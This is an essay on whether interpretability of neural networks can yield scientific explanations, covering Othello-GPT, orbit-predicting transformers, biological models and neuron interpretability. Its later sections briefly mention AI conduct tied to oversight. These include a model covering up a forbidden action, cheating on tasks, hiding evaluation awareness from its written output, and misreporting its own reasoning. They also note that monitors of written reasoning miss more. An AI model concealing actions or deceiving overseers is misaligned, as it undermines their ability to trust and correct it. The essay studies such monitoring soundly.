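A network trained on blood samples or planetary orbits may have learned a regularity that no scientist has noticed. If researchers could find it inside the network, interpretability would help explain the world as well as the model.

### Sullivan's argument about link uncertainty

It may seem obvious that scientists must understand such a network before they can learn about the world from it. The philosopher Emily Sullivan disagrees in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022). She thinks the main obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Her argument has four premises:

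1. Understanding how a model works is different from using the model to understand something else.
2. Scientists can learn from a model without knowing every detail of how it runs. To learn about segregation from Schelling's checkerboard, nobody needs to know which coin moved when. What the checkerboard lacked was evidence that real people move for such reasons, and studies in the early 1990s supplied a little.
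3. Neural networks hide only details of this kind. Their builders know how training works, and can check roughly which inputs matter. A saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the output, can reveal that a wolf detector responds to snow.
4. Equally opaque networks differ in how much scientists can learn from them, and the difference depends on the evidence for the link.

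So opacity is not the main obstacle. Sullivan supports premise 4 with three networks. One recognizes melanoma in photographs of skin, and doctors already have extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer. Another, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It did worse than expected on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, which suggests that it partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. The last network predicted from dating-site photographs which of two people was gay, and was right 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for the theory that hormones before birth shape both faces and sexual orientation. But the network also relied on grooming and poses, which have nothing to do with hormones.

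The weak point is premise 3. Schelling's rule is written down, so sociologists knew what to look for in a real city. Deep Patient provides no such rule, and until someone works out which patterns in the records it relies on, researchers have no claim about patients to test. The melanoma network seems to avoid this problem only because dermatologists had already made the connection, so most of the understanding came from them. Sullivan's criticism of the photograph study also depends on knowing which features the network used. In a later paper, Sullivan says the "higher-level abstract features" a model relies on are what matter. Finding those features is a large part of interpretability research.

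Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, also accepts that scientists need more transparency when mistakes would be more harmful. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions the comparison with toy models like Schelling's. Jensen treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which, like Craver's phenomenal models, describe a phenomenon without giving its causes.

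Opacity and link uncertainty therefore seem to be separate obstacles, and interpretability can remove only opacity. To test how well it does this, researchers have trained networks on artificial worlds whose rules they already know.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change color.

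*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move, such as "A4", was one of 60 arbitrary tokens, and the training data contained no board, colors or rules. After training, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. To rule out memorization, the team trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy had an error rate of 0.02% on games it had never seen.

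A list of Othello moves doesn't directly show who owns a square, because a disc can change color many times. Li and colleagues trained probes to read each square's state from the network's activations. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. Nonlinear probes were wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 25% when they were trained on an untrained network's activations.

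They then tested whether the network used this information. They edited the activations until the probe classified one square as a different color, and compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions had an average of 0.12 wrong or missing moves per position, compared with 2.68 if the edit had done nothing. The edits worked even for boards that can't occur in a legal game, where the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorized moves for impossible boards, so this is strong evidence that it computes its moves from a representation of the board.

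The linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong variable. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network classifies discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" was up to 99.6% accurate, while one for black and white never exceeded about 75%. Adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations changed the predicted moves as expected, with 0.10 errors per position. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found this coding.

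The network's internal representation of the board doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the board representation still changed predictions late in the game, so the network may combine it with simpler shortcuts.

### Orbits without gravity

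Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions. Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $F$ is the force between two bodies, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits, as Kepler did, also learns Newton's law of gravitation.

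A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position of planets from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

Vafa and colleagues didn't look for Newton's law in the activations. They reasoned that a network that had learned the law should need little further training to predict forces. So they trained it further on the forces in about 9,000 solar systems, plus two observations from each of 1,000 test systems, and had it predict the remaining forces in the test systems. Then they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of these predictions:

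| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | $m_1 m_2 / r^2$ |
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)} + 1.45\right) \cdot \frac{1}{1/r + m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

These formulas are nonsense, and each sample gave a different one. The team gave the same examples to a very simple method that used the true masses, positions and velocities. The regression recovered Newton's law from this method's predictions all five times, so the examples were sufficient and the regression program could find the law.

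This shows that the network did not use Newton's law when it learned a new task. It doesn't quite rule out that the network contained something like the law, because further training might not have used it. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked inside the network in *From Kepler to Newton*. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so neighboring positions started out as unrelated symbols. The network had only partly learned which intervals were neighbors, and a circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud in its embeddings. A network that represents positions this poorly can't measure distances well, so it can hardly apply an inverse-square law.

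Liu and colleagues then trained new transformers directly on the coordinates, with some noise added to keep small errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions a network could use. They trained linear probes to read two sets of quantities from the activations, the force on the planet and the shape of its ellipse. A score of 1 is a perfect fit:

| Past positions available | Probe for force | Probe for ellipse |
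|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

It makes sense that a network with only two positions would compute the force. If $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$, $\mathbf{a}_t$ its acceleration and $\Delta t$ the time between steps, then approximately

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} = 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}_t\,(\Delta t)^2$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it toward the sun. For example, suppose a planet moves on a circle of radius 1, in units where its acceleration is also 1, and $\Delta t = 0.2$. It was at $(0.980, -0.199)$ and is now at $(1, 0)$. A straight line would take it to $(1.020, 0.199)$. The acceleration points toward the sun, so the last term is $(-0.04, 0)$, and the new position is $(0.980, 0.199)$, which is back on the circle. A network given only two positions needs the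 acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass, to predict the next position, but a network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse and follow it.

Both kinds of network may therefore contain what a physicist would recognize as a law. However, Liu and colleagues only used probes, so they showed that the networks encode the force or the ellipse but not that they use it. The choice of two positions also relied partly on hindsight. A physicist before Newton would have had no reason to restrict the network this way, especially since the networks with long histories predicted orbits better. Anyone who picked the most accurate network would have found Kepler's ellipses.

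Vafa and colleagues mention that in 2023 Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on orbits. Lemos's team had built Newton's laws of motion into the network's architecture.

### Why one network had the board and the other lacked the force

Training pushes a network toward whatever helps it predict. Legal moves in Othello depend on the state of the board, so keeping track of the board helps a network predict them across millions of different games. But a network can predict a planet's position from its elliptical orbit without calculating any forces, so training may not lead it to represent them.

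Even in Othello, a network may learn only enough of the board to predict legal moves. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on Othello games, then trained them further to output the whole board. The networks' boards were often wrong in places, yet frequently allowed the same moves as the real ones.

In another test, the team gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the networks on 100 examples. A network that relied on the board should give the same answer for two sequences of moves that lead to the same board. The transformer scored 0.70 out of 1 for this consistency, no better than one never trained on Othello games. But training on games did help it learn which player had more discs on the board. It got 95.6% right, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. A network can evidently represent the board without using it for every new task. Perhaps the transformer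 encoded both the board and the order of the moves, and random labels gave it little reason to rely on the board alone.

The board is also a state, not a law. Othello's rule for capturing discs is the same everywhere on the board, but Vafa and colleagues cite an analysis of Othello-GPT that found a "bag of heuristics" instead. For example, when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, one neuron shifts the network toward treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This heuristic applies only to those squares and is sometimes wrong, in which case other parts of the network correct it. The analysis could not rule out that the network also contains a compact algorithm. If the analysis is right, though, someone who didn't know Othello could read the position of every disc from the network and still not find the capturing rule there.

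### Proteins, genes and blood

Vafa told MIT, in *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, that a model's success on problems with known answers would justify more trust in its predictions where the answers are unknown. Biologists are already working on problems with unknown answers. For each finding, we can ask whether it was new, whether anyone has confirmed it outside the model, and whether it explains something or only helps to predict it.

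Posner and colleagues review several attempts. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences, to find features for binding sites, where other molecules attach to a protein, and for common structural patterns. The researchers recognized these features by comparing them with established biology, so the findings weren't new. They help check the method and show that a model can learn biological concepts from sequences alone. But a feature that marks a binding site doesn't explain why a molecule binds there.

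Geneformer and scGPT learn from measurements of gene activity in single cells. Posner and colleagues cite a study that found that the models' attention patterns reflect which genes tend to be active together, not the causal pathways between them. Another study provided an outside test that also counted against a causal reading, because such models did no better than simple baselines at predicting the effect of perturbing genes.

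The most ambitious claim concerns Alzheimer's disease. Dying cells release DNA fragments into the blood, and these fragments carry chemical marks called methylation. The company Prima Mente trained a model called Pleiades on data from such fragments. According to GEN, a biotechnology magazine, Pleiades has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.9 trillion tokens. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* reports that the model detects early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease with high accuracy in groups of patients.

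The interpretability company Goodfire concluded that Pleiades detects Alzheimer's mainly from the lengths of DNA fragments. To test this, Goodfire trained a simple classifier on fragment lengths alone. The classifier scored 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page reports that it also worked on an independent group of patients.

Goodfire describes fragment length as a new class of biomarker for Alzheimer's and the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a model of this kind. Goodfire sells this sort of analysis, so outside researchers should check the claim. The independent group of patients provides evidence from beyond the model's original data, but Goodfire calls its study of the biomarker's robustness a pilot. Goodfire also says the collaboration was meant to narrow down the signals that Prima Mente would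 then have to validate experimentally.

This work also hasn't yet explained the disease. Fragment lengths might differ because different cells are dying. GEN reports that DNA from neurons and several kinds of immune cell helps to predict Alzheimer's, which would be consistent with that explanation. The lengths might also differ because laboratories handled patients' blood differently. Results from an independent group make that less likely, but they can't show whether the difference is part of the disease process or just a consequence of it. So far, interpretability has turned a predictor with billions of parameters into a much simpler one. The simpler predictor is useful because laboratories can measure fragment length directly and biologists can investigate what causes it.

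Goodfire also reports state-of-the-art results in predicting which of 839,000 genetic variants in the public database ClinVar cause disease. These are also predictions, and an explanation would have to include how a variant causes disease. With the Mayo Clinic, Goodfire hopes to find relationships in genome models that go beyond current human knowledge. MIT's Picower Institute says that the model FINGERS-7B has identified new biomarkers for Alzheimer's before symptoms appear. The model also predicts how treatments and changes in diet would affect a patient. Those predictions are causal claims, so they need to be tested in trials in people, however well anyone understands the network.

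### Asking a model to write the law

A language model can also produce a theory by writing it down. Pavel Panchekha gave ChatGPT measurements of planetary positions but told it that they came from a "nano-circuit", to keep it from recalling astronomy. He asked it to find the underlying model and hinted that the model was almost geometrical. If a chatbot answers such a request with an equation, scientists can check it against the data as they would a colleague's, without needing interpretability.

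A theory that a model writes can be true of the world even if it's false about the model. When Claude explained how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, which was not how it had got the answer. But carrying the 1 is a valid way to add. If Claude had been the first to describe it, mathematicians could have proved that it works without tracing any of Claude's features.

Conversely, a model may be able to write a law that it doesn't apply. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that the ten numbers were forces. The models' training text contained plenty of physics, but most of their predictions for the other moments were poor, and symbolic regression on the predictions didn't yield Newton's law. The experiment was small and those models are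 now old, so we can't conclude much from it about what current ones can do. But it shows why a law in a model's answer is weak evidence that the same law governs its predictions.

Extraction is most valuable when a model can't generate text, as with Pleiades, or when its predictions are better than those of any theory it can generate. But researchers have to know what to look for. Liu and colleagues could find forces and ellipses only because Newton and Kepler had already described them. Liu's team suggests adding a program that would search a network's activations for simple relationships and turn them into equations, but says that extracting laws this way from general-purpose models is an open challenge.

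### From a feature to an accepted explanation

To get from a feature inside a network to an explanation of something in the world, researchers would need to take six steps:

1. Find the feature and describe it, with controls to show that the network learned it and the method didn't create it.
2. Change the feature and check that the network's predictions change as expected.
3. Restate the finding as a claim about the world that doesn't mention the network, such as "people with Alzheimer's have DNA fragments of different lengths in their blood."
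4. Test that claim on new data, preferably collected by other people with other equipment.
5. Find out what produces the regularity, by experiment where possible. For fragment length, this might mean studying which cells release the DNA and what cuts it.
6. Compare the resulting explanation with its rivals, and have other groups repeat the work.

Link uncertainty shrinks at steps 4 to 6, where researchers study patients, cells or planets instead of the network. The fragment-length finding has reached step 4. Othello-GPT passed the first two steps convincingly, but there was nothing more to discover because people invented the game's rules.

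Anyone who claims that the network contains a law needs step 2, but whether the law is true doesn't depend on that step. Suppose Goodfire had misread Pleiades, and the model relied on something other than fragment length. If fragment length still distinguished patients from healthy people, it would be just as good a biomarker, and biologists would have just as much reason to ask what causes the difference.

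## Explanations too large to grasp, and patterns above the mechanism

Researchers were lucky to find fragment length in a network with 7 billion parameters, because laboratories can measure it and biologists can ask what causes it. Other networks may not have such a short explanation. If a complete and accurate account of how a large language model picks its next word ran to millions of pages, would it explain anything?

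### From "no simple rule" to "no explanation"

Some AI researchers expect any accurate account to be about that long. Futrell and Mahowald quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, on a network that spots pedestrians in images. He said that if simple rules could do this, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago". They also quote Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, who wrote in 2025 that it may be intractable to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to grasp. A terabyte of plain English would take nearly 1,300 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break.

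Put together, the pessimists' argument goes like this:

1. If simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, programmers would have found them long ago.
2. They didn't, so there are no such rules.
3. To explain the network's decision about an image, someone would have to state the rules it follows for all images.
4. People can't grasp rules that complicated, and an account nobody can grasp explains nothing.
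5. So nobody can explain the decision.

Premise 2 is plausible for pedestrians, but people can also fail to find simple rules because they looked for them in the wrong terms. For example, networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed too complicated to understand until researchers rearranged the numbers by exponent.

The main problem is premise 3, because the size of a model doesn't determine the size of an explanation of one thing it does. Suppose a network misses a pedestrian, but detects the same pedestrian after an engineer edits out the glare on the road. By Woodward's standard, the glare explains the miss, whatever the network does with other images. Similarly, Pythia-1b has a billion parameters, but 19 components account for most of its preference for "are" after "The keys to the cabinet".

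The origin of complicated rules can also have a short explanation. Natural selection explains a great deal about why beetles have the anatomy they do, even though no simple rule describes the anatomy of every beetle.

Hendrycks and Hiscott object to building explanations up from neurons and circuits, but they don't conclude that explanation is hopeless. They would rather work from the top down, starting with representations spread across many neurons. The pessimists are right only about quantity. A model does so many things that even a short explanation of each would add up to more than anyone could take in, just as a reader can follow every page of an encyclopedia without holding all of it in mind.

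### What makes a theory intelligible

An explanation millions of pages long could still meet Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions, which concern logic, laws and truth and don't require that a reader be able to follow the argument. Mathematicians faced a similar case in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough for any map by having a computer check nearly 2,000 configurations. Hardly anyone doubts the theorem today, but many mathematicians have complained that the proof doesn't show why it is true.

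The philosopher Henk de Regt thinks that science aims at understanding, and that scientists can understand a phenomenon only through a theory that is intelligible to them. In 2005 he and Dennis Dieks proposed that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognize its characteristic consequences without exact calculations.

Their main example was the theory behind the ideal gas law. A liter of air at room temperature contains about $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ molecules. A complete account would give the position and velocity of each one, and a big enough computer could use it to predict the pressure on the walls. The shorter account starts with one molecule of mass $m$ that bounces back and forth along a box of length $L$ at speed $v$. It hits the right-hand wall once every $2L/v$ seconds and delivers a momentum of $2mv$ each time, so its average push is $mv^2/L$. If we divide by the area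 of the wall and add up all $N$ molecules, the pressure is

$$P = \frac{N m\,\overline{v^2}}{V}$$

where $V$ is the volume of the box and $\overline{v^2}$ is the average squared speed in that direction. Temperature measures the same average, since $m\,\overline{v^2} = kT$, so we arrive at $P = NkT/V$.

Anyone who has followed this can answer new questions without the equation. Heating the gas makes the molecules hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure rises. Squeezing it also raises the pressure, because the molecules have less far to travel between hits. The complete list of molecules supports the same predictions, but nobody could see them in it. Readers can also guess where the short account will fail, because it ignores the attraction between molecules, which matters when a gas is close to turning into a liquid.

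By this test, the trigonometric account of modular addition is intelligible, but a printout of the same network's weights isn't. Whether a theory passes depends on who is using it. Christiaan Huygens thought it absurd that gravity could act across empty space, but later physicists worked with the idea every day. So an explanation that is too large to grasp now can become intelligible with better variables or better software.

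An explanation can be intelligible but false. Claude said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, which is easy to understand but isn't how Claude got the answer. A how-actually explanation that people can use has to be both accurate and intelligible. An account that is accurate but not intelligible is better described as a record of the mechanism, which someone may be able to turn into an explanation.

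It isn't clear that language models have anything like the temperature of a gas. The gas law works because the molecules are interchangeable and their differences average out, but swapping the output weights of two neurons will usually change how a model behaves. Simon and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic about finding coarse laws of training. They say a theory should give up detail for insight, since a map as detailed as the world would be as big as the world. But such laws probably wouldn't explain why a particular model prefers "are".

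### Real patterns

Futrell and Mahowald think grammar might be the coarse description that fits a language model. They take the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who asked when a pattern is really there and when we are only imposing it.

Dennett's favorite illustration was John Conway's Game of Life, played on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbors are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. All other cells turn off or stay off. Certain groups of five cells, called gliders, reappear one square further along the diagonal every four steps. Recording every cell for 400 steps on a grid of a million cells takes 400 million bits. If the grid contains only a glider, we can instead give its starting square (20 bits), direction (2 bits) and stage in the cycle (2 bits), and anyone who knows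 what gliders do can reconstruct the rest from those 24 bits.

Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list. This is close to Katzir's measure of a good theory. Real patterns can have exceptions. A glider stops being a glider when it runs into something, but "it will keep moving diagonally" is a good description until then. Dennett thought beliefs were such patterns. We can predict that someone will take an umbrella because she believes it will rain, even though we know nothing about her neurons.

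Futrell and Mahowald say the same about grammar. Linguistic theory describes and predicts what speakers and language models do, and they think that is enough to count it as real, even if no circuit in a brain or a network corresponds to its rules. If they are right, linguists already have a short and useful account of something very complicated, which also answers the pessimists.

Commenting on Futrell and Mahowald's article, Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman asked whether the patterns are in the language or in the head. They also suspected that Futrell and Mahowald had the idea backwards. In the Game of Life, simple rules produce complicated patterns, whereas Futrell and Mahowald put a simple grammar on top of a messy network. Futrell and Mahowald replied that beliefs are a better comparison than the Game of Life. Brain activity is far messier than the beliefs we attribute to people, and probably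 nothing in the head consistently corresponds to a belief. Dennett pointed out that we believe things we have never thought about, such as that the moon is not made of cheese.

That deals well with the second doubt. Nefdt and Ladyman's question about location is harder to dismiss, because a pattern in behavior is weak evidence of what produces it. Two networks can store different information about the nouns and still choose the right verb every time, so subject-verb agreement is an equally real pattern in the output of both, as it is in the text of newspapers.

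Raphaël Millière, the other commentator, was broadly sympathetic but thought Futrell and Mahowald were underselling interpretability, because researchers can look beneath the pattern and test which algorithm a network has learned. Futrell and Mahowald agree that this is worth doing but doubt that the answers will be clean. They expect results such as "these constructions share some structure here" more often than a textbook algorithm, because networks spread their computations over many parts. They add that brains wouldn't meet a requirement to have a circuit that implements a rule exactly, and that linguists may have to get used to "shades of gray".

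So far the evidence supports both views, in different cases. For modular addition, researchers could tell the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm and predict how each would fail. For questions and clefts in Pythia, they have found shared attention heads but no algorithm. Either way, the mechanism matters even to someone who cares only about the pattern. In a discussion of meaning, Futrell and Mahowald make this point with genetics. Mendel's ratios were real before anyone knew about DNA, and molecular biology has not made them obsolete. But the way chromosomes carry genes explains why the ratios sometimes fail. Genes close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, contrary to Mendel's rule that traits are passed on independently. Experiments on a network could do the same for grammar by finding sentences where the model's mechanism departs from the linguist's rule.

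### Readable neurons in unreadable numbers

In late 2026 interpretability researchers still disagreed about how messy the lower level is. Most had avoided analyzing single neurons for years, because many neurons respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers usually attributed this to superposition and used sparse autoencoders to address it.

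Nick Cammarata helped establish that view but now rejects it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argued that the classic evidence for superposition had been misread. The last layer of InceptionV1, the image model in which researchers first studied these neurons, had looked almost entirely uninterpretable. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with size and training data unchanged, Cammarata finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job when he counts positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many neurons that seem to mix topics have extended from one pattern to related ones. One that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain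 "iy".

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what we count as one job. But a study from Anthropic, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), supports the hypothesis. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the Gospel of John and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, and in both cases it makes "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons mostly stood for concepts connected with the fact.

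If these results hold up, they weaken the case that networks are made of unintelligible parts, but they do little to reduce the number of parts an explanation must cover. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, report that only a small share of neurons matters for any one token. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models, counting the neurons each model must keep for its error to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it needs about twenty times as many for each token. On this measure, a full account of a single prediction gets longer as models grow, even if every neuron in it has a clear label.

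### From complete accounts to usable tools

The largest teams have meanwhile set more modest goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's team in December 2025, announced a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions the team could measure. Anthropic's team made a similar change the next year. Its long-term goal had been to understand networks fully by taking them apart and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team now favors work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, and the need for help with safety has become more urgent. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the written reasoning may miss more.

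What has gone better, according to Lindsey, is turning activations into text. The leading method comes from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They start with two copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer $V$ learns to turn an activation $h$ into a written description, and the reconstructor $R$ learns to turn the description back into an activation. Training reduces the error

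$$\|h - R(V(h))\|^2$$

so a description earns a good score when it contains enough for $R$ to rebuild the original numbers.

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, auditors used the method to look for problems. Some descriptions mentioned that Claude was being evaluated, although its written output did not, and the researchers backed up these findings with other methods. Anthropic also reports that descriptions helped to identify particular training data as the source of a fault that made an early version sometimes answer English questions in other languages. Lindsey says that some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its models now rely on tools of this type, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

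### Chomsky's complaint, one level up

The training objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. $V$ and $R$ could reach an equally low error using a code that no person could understand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explicitly train for readable or faithful descriptions. The text is presumably in English because both copies started as models of English.

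Researchers have trained one large network to predict the internal states of another. This is much like what Chomsky's imaginary scientists did when they filmed bees and forecast the next swarm, except that the researchers are predicting a language model instead of bees. Suppose a monitor could read a model's activations and predict with 99% accuracy whether the model was about to cheat on a task. Its users would know when to step in, but not why the model cheats. If the monitor were itself a language model, they would also have a second set of billions of parameters to explain.

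The same goes for descriptions of neurons. Tigges and colleagues check theirs partly by testing whether a reader of the description can tell which text activates the neuron (detection) and how strongly (simulation). Both tests measure prediction, and Heap and colleagues found that descriptions of features in a large random network can do about as well on such a test as descriptions of features in a trained one.

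Judging tools by their predictions also favors the less intelligible ones. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Anyone who wanted only the best detector would choose the classifier and learn nothing about the model. But the neurons also helped to show how most of the "unlearning" methods tested, which are supposed to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, appear to hide it instead. A test of the model's answers alone could easily have counted this as successful unlearning.

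Interventions can help here too. Since the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can edit a description and see whether the model's behavior changes to match. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that edits changed Claude's output in specific examples, but also that descriptions can contain false claims and depend on the layer they come from. An edit that works is evidence that the model uses something the description mentions, but it doesn't show that every sentence in the description is true.

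Anthropic's change of priorities can still be reasonable, because a tool can detect unwanted behavior without explaining it, just as a smoke alarm works without a theory of combustion. But Lindsey's team also wants to find the root causes of unwanted behavior, which takes more than detection. To explain why a model covered up a forbidden action, investigators need to know what would have made it act differently. A causal explanation of one incident is much smaller than a complete account of the model, and perhaps more achievable. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) holds the field to its original ambition, which included anticipating dangerous behavior before anyone had seen it, even in models that nobody had built yet. An explanation of one incident helps with that only if the same causes operate elsewhere.

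### Illusions of understanding

Fluent text can also make people think they understand more than they do. In a 2024 *Nature* article, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned of this risk from AI tools in science generally, fearing that scientists would produce more while understanding less. Scientists may overrate how deeply they understand something because a tool has explained it. They may also believe they are considering every hypothesis when they are considering only those the tool can test.

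The evidence comes mostly from psychology experiments. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zippers and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out, step by step, how the devices work. In 2015 Keil, Matthew Fisher and Mariel Goddu found that people who had just looked up explanations online became more confident that they could explain unrelated things. In 2016 Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told people about invented phenomena, such as a rock that glows. People claimed to understand the glow better if they read that scientists had explained it, even though they hadn't seen the explanation. The effect disappeared when people were told the explanation was secret.

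These experiments tested members of the public and students, not scientists with AI tools, so Messeri and Crockett are extrapolating. Specialists may be more careful about their own subject. But interpretability researchers can also be misled. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron in BERT could convincingly seem to stand for one simple concept in text from one dataset and a quite different one in text from another.

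If Cammarata is right, superposition is a much larger example. He and Chris Olah found the circuit that introduced the idea in 2019, in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of unrelated neurons for dogs. The circuit persuaded much of the field, including Cammarata, who writes that it was the only one of its kind he ever saw. The new picture deserves the same suspicion, since the 90% figure comes from preliminary audits. Rozenblit and Keil's procedure suggests an easy check. Before changing a neuron or a written description, researchers could write down exactly what they expect the model to do, then count how often they are wrong.
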